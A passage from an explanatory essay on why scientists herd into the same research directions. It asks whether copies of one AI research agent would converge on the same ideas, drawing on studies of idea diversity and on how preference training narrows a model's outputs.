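Larrègue and Gingras also reject the claim that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 made American scientists cite older work. The average age of references was already rising, and in Web of Science data for 1995 to 2024 it was almost identical in the United States (10 years) and the United Kingdom (9.9 years). They accept that younger and older scientists have different referencing habits, but they object, reasonably, it seems, to treating those habits as a measure of innovation.

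Even a perfect measure of disruption would be of little use for measuring crowding. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), which covers 41 million papers, finds that disruptive papers tend to replace the dominant ideas within a topic, while novel papers tend to extend dominant ideas to other topics. A young scientist could therefore publish very disruptive work in the field's most crowded topic, while an older one who combines distant ideas might be moving away from that topic.

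### How much of the inequality could be justified?

The gap between popular and neglected kinases is about ninety to one, but even that could be justified if returns diminish slowly. In the model used for the twelve agents, each attempt on a direction multiplies its marginal payoff by 1 − p, where p is an attempt's chance of success. Ninety attempts on one kinase and one on another give equal marginal payoffs only if the first kinase is worth

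(1 − p)^(−89)

times as much as the second. If p is 0.02, the popular kinase has to be about six times as valuable, which is easy to believe of a protein involved in a common cancer. If p is 0.05, it has to be about 96 times as valuable, which is much harder to believe of fifty kinases at once. Nobody knows the right value of p, and research on a kinase yields many results of different worth, so the model can only show how sensitive the answer is.

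The case that research attention is unjustifiably unequal is strongest where importance can be partly held constant. Nuclear receptors are the best example, because biologists found many of them together and had little basis for preferring one to another. But the family has only 48 receptors, and good probes may be developed for those that are already popular. The evidence from write-ups covers many more genes but doesn't show how many of the abandoned hits deserved further work. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function after two decades of intensive molecular and genetic analysis, and leaves open whether the cause is social patterns or unusual biology.

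Attention in biomedicine is extremely unequal. Available tools and earlier literature probably account for a substantial part of the inequality, but these measurements don't quantify how much. Almost all the detailed evidence comes from biomedicine, where researchers may have to spend years making reagents before they can study a neglected protein. A mathematician who picks a neglected conjecture faces no such delay, so the figures for kinases and receptors may be a poor guide to how unequal attention is in other fields.

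## Why do scientists herd, and which causes apply to AI agents?

Biologists keep returning to the same proteins partly because of tools and earlier literature. Scientists also influence one another through the choices they see others make and through rivalry, reputation and peer review. Copies of a model can converge without influencing one another because they share a prior, and herding would add to that convergence. Economists have studied these pressures in people but not in AI agents, so applying their results to copies of a model is an inference.

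### Copying other people's choices

In an *information cascade*, people ignore their own evidence because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that this can happen among rational people who have no wish to conform.

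Suppose researchers choose in turn between directions A and B. Exactly one works, and at the start each is equally likely to be the one. Every researcher has a private signal, such as pilot data, that is right two times in three. Each sees what earlier researchers chose, but not their data.

One signal for A makes the odds 2 to 1 in its favour. The first researcher has such a signal and picks A, and the second also picks A. If the second had a signal for B, the two signals would have cancelled out, and the second would have picked B, because Banerjee assumes that people follow their own signal in a tie. The third can therefore infer that both had signals for A, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If the third's own signal favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the third still picks A.

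The third researcher would have picked A with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and also picks A, as does everyone after.

The exact odds depend on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin. The second choice of A is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from the toss, and the odds after two choices are only 2.5 to 1 in favor of A. A contrary signal cuts them to 1.25 to 1, so the third researcher still picks A.

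Under Banerjee's rule, the herd chooses the wrong direction one time in five, and with coin tosses, two times in seven. A researcher who trusted only their own signal would be wrong one time in three, so joining the herd makes sense for each person. But herding wastes evidence. If a hundred researchers pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

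Banerjee illustrates this with 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. A is a very slight favourite to begin with. Ninety-nine diners have signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first, and all 100 go to A. Banerjee also finds that a large enough population would do better if the first few people had to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. This matters for research because often only one person has to find the right answer. In Banerjee's main model, which has many options, there is some chance that nobody picks the correct one, however large the population. If people ignored one another, somebody in a large population would almost certainly pick it.

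Both papers are theoretical. Banerjee mentions academics who work on "hot" topics as a possible example of herding, but has no data on them. Cascades should also be weaker in science than in the models, because scientists publish evidence as well as making choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary ones will reverse the herd. Publishing evidence probably does more to prevent herding in which results scientists accept than in which topics they choose, since they seldom publish their reasons for choosing a topic or the pilot work that put them off one.

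The other difference is that each researcher gets less credit in a crowded direction. In the example, the third researcher with a signal for B thinks A has a two-thirds chance of working. But splitting the credit for A three ways gives an expected share of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for working on B alone. If we ignore later arrivals, the third researcher should pick B, and the cascade never starts.

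The arithmetic is different for copies of one model, because their signals are not independent. If twelve copies favour A because of the same training, a copy that sees the other eleven choose A gets no new evidence about A. Its odds should stay at 2 to 1, and counting the others' choices as separate evidence would make it badly overconfident. A cascade can't suppress independent information here, because the copies have none. They are all wrong together one time in three, which is worse than the one in five for a herd of independent researchers.

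Cascades become possible once copies gather their own evidence, for example by running different pilot experiments. They are then easier to remedy than cascades among people, because a designer can make every agent post its results along with its choice, whereas a scientist may have good reasons to keep results private until publication.

### Racing to publish first

Scientists may also converge because they want credit for the same discoveries. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records when teams were working on the same structure at the same time. It also has objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, which let Hill and Stein separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

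Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race than those at the 10th, an increase of more than 60% on a base of about 6%. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

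Promising structures attract more competition, but even among those with high potential, only about one in ten was in a recorded race. The true share may be higher, because a team that gives up halfway deposits nothing.

High-potential proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without rushing. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so being first should matter less to them. Quality still fell with potential in these groups, but much less steeply. The difference suggests that competition alone lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein consider a conservative estimate. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work,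 at an estimated cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

The structural-genomics groups also chose less-studied proteins, with an average of 2.2 earlier papers, compared with 6.7 for other researchers' proteins. Races involved 3% of their structures, compared with 8% of other researchers' structures. Researchers with different instructions and rewards can evidently spread out more. It's unclear how much of this came from the weaker pressure to publish and how much from being told to cover neglected proteins.

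Being beaten to a result harms scientists less than they tend to think. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners got more attention. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who considerably overestimated how likely they were to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. This exaggerated fear should make scientists hurry, but it should also keep some of them away from the most popular proteins.

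An AI agent has no career, so rivalry is a weaker cause of herding among copies. It still has some effect, because the companies and scientists who run agents compete and can instruct or train them to reach a famous result first. Removing rivalry would also remove one reason to leave a crowded direction, since copies don't have to share credit with the others working on it.

### Working in a star's field

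A famous scientist can affect what everyone else in a field does. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They grouped papers into small subfields by topic, and compared the subfields of the scientists who died with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

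After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the rise came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations increased by about 38%, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, the influx of outsiders after a star's death was about 13% where the star had above-median citations and about 4% where the star had fewer, although they caution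 that such comparisons only show correlations. Entry was also weaker where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

This is closer to homogenization than to crowding. Total output in the subfields rose by only about 5%, and that estimate is imprecise, so the deaths are weak evidence that too many or too few people had been working there. The range of ideas did change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream topics but drew on different and more recent literature.

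Copies of a model have no reputation at stake when they contradict a famous scientist, but their training data could still make them defer to one. A star's papers, and the papers that build on them, make up much of the text about a subfield, so they probably influence which directions a model trained on that text rates as promising. That text remains after the star dies, but the model was also trained on the outside literature that the newcomers brought with them, and could use it without changing fields. It is therefore hard to say without measurement whether stars influence copies more or less than they influence human scientists.

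### Reviewers who mark down novelty

Even a scientist who wants to try something unusual normally has to persuade reviewers to fund it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise.

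Random assignment rules out harsher reviewers as the reason novel proposals scored badly. The low scores may still have been right, since novel projects may fail more often. But scientists who expect such scores have a reason to propose something more familiar, and then the novel idea never reaches a reviewer.

With AI agents, the reviewer may be another copy of the model that had the idea. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority vote, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal. If the reviewers err independently, the panel rejects it 16% of the time. Five copies that always agree reject it 30% of the time. Independent human reviewers lose this advantage if most of them dislike novelty. If each has a 60% chance of rejecting the proposal, a panel of five rejects it 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single reviewer.

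The more serious difference probably comes after a rejection. A scientist can take the proposal to another funder, whose reviewers may see it differently. If that funder uses the same model, it will likely reject the proposal too. Model judges would therefore strengthen this cause of herding if they share the human tendency to mark down novelty or have some other consistent bias against unusual work.

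### When early data make one project attractive

The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to search where data are already available instead of where the best answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) argues that data on past attempts can hinder discovery when they reveal an attractive project that isn't the best one.

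An example simpler than their model shows why. In each of two rounds, two researchers each choose a gene to work on, and both see all the results. They both know that gene A is worth 5 per round to each researcher who works on it. Gene B is untested. It has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing.

A researcher who tests B in the first round can expect 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2. If B turns out to be worth 10, both researchers switch to it in the second round and gain 5 each, so the test gives each of them an expected benefit of 1.5. The pair would gain 1 overall, but the researcher who runs the test would lose 0.5. Each would prefer the other to run it, so neither does. If early data had shown that A was worthless, both would have been willing to test B immediately.

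Hoelzemann and colleagues found this kind of free-riding in a laboratory experiment. Participants made fewer breakthroughs and earned less when they were shown the value of an enticing project, because they relied on others to produce new data.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also studied genetic research on human diseases. Some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so scientists collect data on them first, largely regardless of their importance in a disease. The researchers used this overlap to isolate the effect of early data. They found that diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. Competition reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Some of this gap could be sensible, since finding a better target is worth less once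 a good one exists. Their experiment is useful here because participants' own earnings fell.

Early data probably influences copies of a model more strongly than it influences people, because the copies have learned from the same published results and have no private experience to set against them. Free-riding is easier to prevent among agents, because an organisation that owns all of them can reward them for their combined results. In the example, two agents with that goal would test gene B, while agents that each try to do as well as possible on the current task would not.

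### Comparing the causes

Scientists also stay in crowded fields because switching would require retraining, but this hardly affects agents. Shared training affects copies of a model more than it affects people, and it acts before any of the other causes can.

In the table, "evidence" marks entries based on measured behaviour, and "reasoning" marks those based on theoretical models or on how copies work.

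| Cause | In human scientists? | In copies of one model? | Strength in copies | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascades | Plausible (reasoning) | Only if copies have private evidence (reasoning) | Weaker | Identical copies have no independent information to lose, and agents can share results cheaply |
| Career incentives and racing | Yes (evidence) | Only through owners' goals (reasoning) | Weaker | Agents have no careers, though they also lose the rivalry that spreads people out |
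| Dominant figures | Yes (evidence) | Possibly, through training text (reasoning) | Unclear | Copies risk no reputation, but a star's work may shape what they find promising |
| Reviewers who mark down novelty | Yes (evidence) | If models act as judges (reasoning) | Stronger if the judges are biased | Every copy tends to give the same verdict |
| Attractive early data | Yes (evidence) | Yes (reasoning) | Stronger | All copies learn from the same data, though shared rewards can limit free-riding |
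| Cost of retraining | Yes (reasoning) | Hardly (reasoning) | Weaker | New instructions take seconds |
| Common training | Loosely (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) | Stronger | Copies have identical weights |

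## Do AI research agents propose the same directions?

Shared training should be the strongest cause of convergence among copies of a model, but so far only reasoning supports this. Researchers can test it by collecting ideas from agents and measuring how similar they are. Most who have done so found AI ideas more alike than human ones, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

### Measuring how alike ideas are

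Two proposals can express one idea in different words, so researchers compare meanings instead of wording. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Geometrically, each list is an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the *cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine. The usual measure of how widely n ideas spread is the average distance over all pairs,

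D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)),

where e_i is the embedding of idea i and the sum covers each pair once.

Researchers also count duplicates. They choose a similarity threshold, such as a cosine of 0.8, remove every idea that is more similar than this to one they have kept, and report how many remain. The result depends on how many ideas they started with. Suppose a model draws at random from a pool of 200 equally likely ideas. Twelve draws give 11.7 different ideas on average, with almost no duplicates. But 4,000 draws from the same pool give 200 different ideas, and 95% of the draws are duplicates.

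The *Vendi score* gives the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. Put the similarities between all n ideas in a matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by n. Its eigenvalues λ_i, which describe how the set spreads over independent dimensions, then add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Four identical ideas have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, so they score 1. Four unrelated ideas have four eigenvalues of ¼ and score 4.

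Unlike the average distance, the Vendi score is sensitive to clusters. If four ideas form two pairs, with identical ideas within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs, their average distance is 0.67 and their Vendi score is 2. Four ideas that are all 0.67 apart have the same average distance but score about 3.5.

All three methods depend on the embedding model. One model may place any two papers about wind turbines close together, while another separates them by research question. A distance therefore means little without a human baseline measured the same way.

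### Why novelty scores miss concentration

Researchers usually evaluate AI-generated ideas one at a time, by having experts or another model rate how novel and feasible each one is. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) point out in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that a single idea can look novel, feasible and coherent even if its source keeps producing the same kind of idea. If twelve agents all propose the same little-studied gene, each proposal deserves a high novelty score even though the twelve contain only one idea.

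Automated research systems often lack even an individual novelty check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty, a figure given as approximate.

In an early experiment, an AI agent produced novel research ideas but repeated itself heavily. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it seven topics in research on prompting language models, such as reducing bias. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from judged the agent's best ideas more novel than those of 49 human experts. The agent had generated 4,000 candidates per topic, but removing duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8 left only about 200, or 5%. It repeated itself even though each prompt included ten randomly selected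 relevant papers, listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them.

The figure of 200 comes from a 2024 model and has no human counterpart, because nobody asked an expert for 4,000 ideas on one topic. One person would presumably start repeating themselves too, though different people seem to repeat one another less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cites Kornish and Ulrich (2011), who found little redundancy when people generate ideas in parallel, even in narrow domains, although they studied innovation, not science.

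Crowding also depends on how often each of the 200 ideas came up. Twelve copies of the agent would seldom choose the same idea if each idea accounted for about twenty of the 4,000, but about three of them would choose the same one if it accounted for a thousand. A smaller test suggests that overlap can occur even in small groups. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one future direction to each of 24 researchers, using information about that researcher, and four of them received an idea that another researcher also received.

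### A comparison with human papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas across 12 fields. For each idea, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose a research question and a method.

The study used five frameworks, which are software that organises a model's work. The simplest made a single request to the model. AIScientist revised its idea over several rounds, and ResearchAgent developed a problem, a method and an experiment in stages. Agent Laboratory set up a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between competing hypotheses. All except the simplest could search for further papers, but only ones published no later than the starting papers. Every framework instructed the model to propose something novel.

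Each framework ran with five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 4 14B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 35B and GPT-5.4. To reduce the effect of writing style, Tang and Yang had a model rewrite all ideas and human papers in a common format, then embedded only the question and method of each.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
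| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score of similar papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The breadth measure uses the starting papers themselves as the human papers, while the other measures use later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

The breadth of AI ideas is only 7.5% lower, but a small gap in average distance can correspond to a much larger gap in the number of distinct ideas. A thousand ideas all exactly 0.554 apart would have a Vendi score of 91, compared with 122 if they were all 0.599 apart. With twelve ideas, the scores would be 6.8 and 7.4. Real ideas form clusters, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the same gap matters more in a large population of agents.

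The gap appears with every framework and every model, and in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, the one exception, AI ideas were slightly more spread out than human papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI ideas in mathematics still stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did.

Switching models added little variety. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with about 0.550 for ideas from the same model, averaged across the five models. Drawing every pair of ideas from two different models would therefore close only about two-fifths of the gap with human papers. Ideas from different frameworks were a similar distance apart, at 0.572. These results are evidence that premise 2 of the crowding argument, that copies rank directions alike, also holds to some extent across companies.

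Moving further from the starting papers did not make ideas more varied either. Agent Laboratory's ideas were at a distance of 0.382 from the starting papers, much closer to the human figure of 0.410 than to the simplest framework's 0.265. Yet Agent Laboratory had the lowest breadth of the five frameworks, at 0.541, meaning that its ideas were often similar to each other.

Some of this sameness may come from the prompt rather than the learned prior. Agent Laboratory's prompt tells the agents to specify which machine-learning models to use, and Tang and Yang used it in every field, including sociology and parasite ecology. Every copy running on Agent Laboratory would still share the prompt.

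### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also asked what was new about each idea. About 90.4% introduced a method that did not appear in the five starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

In one of their examples, the five starting papers were about how neural networks can capture links between distant parts of a graph. Using Gemma, the five frameworks proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five are new components for the same purpose, and most recombine random walks and polynomial methods from the starting papers. They count as five directions rather than one only if a new method for the same question counts as a new direction. All five would fail if that question turned out to be unimportant.

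The 10.5% figure needs some caution. Tang and Yang did not report how often human papers introduce a new question by the same test, and most human papers probably address questions that somebody has already asked. The labels also came from language models. When three models repeated the labelling as a check, all three agreed on 74% of the question labels. The remaining 26% is more than twice the share of ideas that were labelled as containing a new question.

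Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study that compared AI ideas with human ones. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model for a new idea based on them. An automated annotator, which agreed closely with human checkers, then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

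Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas were motivated by connecting separate literatures or methods, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 23% to 39% of the AI ideas and 5% of the human ones. The human papers more often explained, measured or built something, or identified a way it could fail.

Chen and colleagues summarise the spread with an entropy that equals 1 when all seven categories are equally common. Raising 7 to the power of this entropy gives an effective number of categories, as the Vendi score does for ideas. For motivations, the human papers score 0.926, or about 6.1 effective categories. The most varied model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 0.758, or 4.4, and the least varied, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 0.550, or 2.9. For methods, the most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes much closer to the human papers, with 5.5 effective categories compared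 with 6.0. Models seem to be better at varying methods than motivations.

Part of this may come from the task. The prompt contained several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. Two ideas can also both connect separate literatures and have nothing else in common, so the categories are stronger evidence of a shared habit than of a shared research direction.

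### How far the human comparison can be trusted

The same problem affects Tang and Yang's results, because each of their agents began with five papers. An idea that blends five papers will tend to lie near their average, and the averages of different sets of five vary less than individual papers do. AI ideas would then have less breadth than human papers even if the models had no preferences in common. Human scientists also draw on much more than five abstracts, including conversations, failed experiments and the equipment available to them. A fairer test would give the same five abstracts to human researchers and ask each for an idea.

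The human figure for distance is also probably too high. A later paper may cite one of the five only for a statistical technique while studying something unrelated, and it would still count as human research that had moved far from its starting point.

The design may also understate how alike copies of a model are. Each combination of model, framework and starting papers ran only once, so no two copies received the same input. If an organisation gave twelve copies the same instructions and reading, there would be less to make their proposals differ.

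Four of the five models are also fairly small open ones, with 8 to 35 billion weights. Larger models may not do better, since GPT-5.4 had the widest gap, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Its figures are less certain than the others because it accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, and its runs all used papers from 2022.

The other two measures in the table are less informative about crowding. Tang and Yang define a field's frontier as the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers. Covering more of these keywords requires anticipating what will be popular, so an agent that worked on a neglected topic would score badly. The agents' low score is still evidence against the idea that they are ahead of human scientists, but it doesn't show that they are crowding.

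The citation measure is weaker still. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang averaged the citation scores of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this on human papers, the result had a correlation of only about 0.155 with a paper's own citation score, so it accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than every individual framework's score (0.411 to 0.427), which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary average. GPT-5.4's ideas scored about the same as human papers.

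### What scientists thought of the ideas

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's puzzle and some background, leaving out the preprint's own hypothesis. One puzzle was why loans for which a whole group is liable have higher repayment rates than individual loans. The preprint's hypothesis was that group members monitor and put pressure on one another.

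Nineteen of the models answered directly and produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper. The other seven, two of which could also search the web, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their hypotheses differed more from one another, from those of the other models and from the human ones. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models produce more or less varied hypotheses than scientists. They also found no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike. This fits Tang and Yang's data, in which switching models had a small effect.

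Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have few examples to learn from because scientists rarely publish null results. The shortage of null hypotheses could make crowding last longer. If no agent proposes that a popular gene has no effect on a disease, the agents are less likely to plan the experiment that would lead everyone to pursue other directions.

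The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. A model asked why group loans have higher repayment rates has little room to propose a null hypothesis, because the difference is already given. The human hypotheses also came from finished papers, whose authors may have known the results when they wrote the hypotheses.

Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings of AI hypotheses based on their own papers. These ratings measure which ideas scientists would take up. Unlike the embeddings, they can't be used to measure how much the models repeat one another, because each scientist saw the five hypotheses that were easiest to tell apart. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own and gave more weight to whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than to whether it was novel.

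When AI systems act as collaborators, humans filter their suggestions. If scientists each choose the suggestion closest to their own work, they will probably keep working on different problems, because their work already differs. But they will also tend to pass over suggestions that would take them into new areas.

Agents that work without humans have to rely on a model's judgment of which ideas are best. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. Experts can be wrong about which hypotheses will succeed, but these low correlations give little reason to think that a ranking shared by thousands of copies of a model would be accurate.

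### What to expect from newer models

GPT-5.4's narrow range in Tang and Yang's data suggests that the problem is not going away. Bao and colleagues' results might suggest that it is, since the leading models now reason before answering, but all the models they asked for hypotheses date from 2025 or earlier.

Both findings can be right because they rest on different comparisons. Bao and colleagues mainly compared different models working on the same puzzle, whereas Tang and Yang's figure for GPT-5.4 compares one model's ideas across a research area. Models could become less like one another while each still produces a narrow range of ideas. This would help a scientific community that uses many models, but not an organisation that runs thousands of copies of one. There also seems to be no single trend among newer models. Of those that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet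 4.6 were clearly more varied in their motivations than GPT-5.4-mini, which was about as narrow as the small open models.

The most recent results come from *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on research in quantitative finance. Over several rounds, the agents propose factors, signals meant to predict returns. The correlation between factors' values measures sameness better than embeddings do, because two factors with very different descriptions are effectively the same idea if their values rise and fall together. The average correlation between candidate factors in the same round was 0.31 and 0.37 for two GPT models, but 0.62 and 0.54 for the two other models.

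The gap between models widened over successive rounds. By the sixth round, GPT-6.1 Sol was still proposing about 15 hypotheses, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was down to 6. In one task, DeepSeek proposed only two to four hypotheses per round from the second round on, and nearly all of them adjusted the weights of the same three factors. GPT-6.1 Sol was still producing 21 to 29 weakly correlated hypotheses in that task.

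At least one current model can therefore keep generating varied ideas within a single run. But the crowding argument is about variety between runs, and a second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol might propose the same 25 hypotheses as the first. Testing this would require starting many copies of a current model with identical instructions, letting each choose its own question, and counting how many chose each direction. Si and colleagues came closest to this in 2024, but they gave their agent the topic and showed it a list of its earlier proposals.

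## Why do the same ideas keep coming out of language models?

A language model learns its prior in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting *base model* so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. Both stages favour familiar ideas, but in different ways.

### What pretraining contributes

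Suppose that 40% of papers on a disease propose gene A as the cause, 30% gene B, 20% gene C and 10% gene D. A base model trained on these papers should name the genes with about the same probabilities, whether or not gene A is the real cause, because matching those frequencies best predicts the text.

The base model therefore favours popular ideas only in proportion to their popularity. If twelve copies each named one gene, about five would name A and one would name D, but together they would usually name most of the genes on the list.

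### How preference training sharpens the prior

In a common form of post-training, raters compare answers, and developers fit a reward r(y) that predicts which answers y the raters will prefer. Training then changes the model's probabilities π(y) to maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability. The first sum is the expected reward. The second, called the KL penalty, grows as the model moves away from the base model, and β sets how much it counts. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

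π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text whatever its quality. They model the reward as q(y) + α·ln π₀(y), where q is true quality and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(q(y)/β).

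If the four genes are equally good candidates, the quality term is the same for all four and drops out. When α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the base probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so dividing each cube by 0.1 gives the new probabilities.

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
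| Probability after sharpening | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Expected copies out of twelve, before | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Expected copies out of twelve, after | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chance that all twelve copies miss gene D rises from 28% to 89%, although no rater thought D was a worse candidate. A much better idea can still overcome the bias. D's quality would have to be about 4.2β higher for it to become as likely as A, compared with 1.4β higher if raters had no bias.

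Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score chatbot answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A conventional answer may be easier to follow, in which case α includes some real merit. The estimates also use log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be put directly into the exponent. Finally, the raters were judging chatbot answers, and their ratings may be a poor guide to how people judge research ideas.

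Sharpening also doesn't require typicality bias. Even if α is zero, a quality difference of 2β between two ideas multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 7.4. When β is small, a slight preference that raters share can become a near-certain choice.

There is some evidence of this pattern in research ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared research proposals from several models and found that those trained more towards human preferences produced a narrower range of ideas without a matching gain in quality. But the models also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

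### Which stage removes the variety?

Preference training may not be the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a version from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The "Think" version, which reasons before answering, lost 62% of the base model's diversity while learning to imitate example answers, and only another 4% in preference training. The "Instruct" version lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. Both kept little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, kept 93% on average.

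The source of the examples probably explains much of the difference. Think's examples came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Training a model on another model's answers, called *distillation*, can pass on the other model's habits as well as its skills.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on one coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, Think and Instruct both produced much more uniform stories than the base model, but a model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. An organisation that replaced its research agents with base models might get more varied ideas, but many would probably be useless.

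### Why separate models agree

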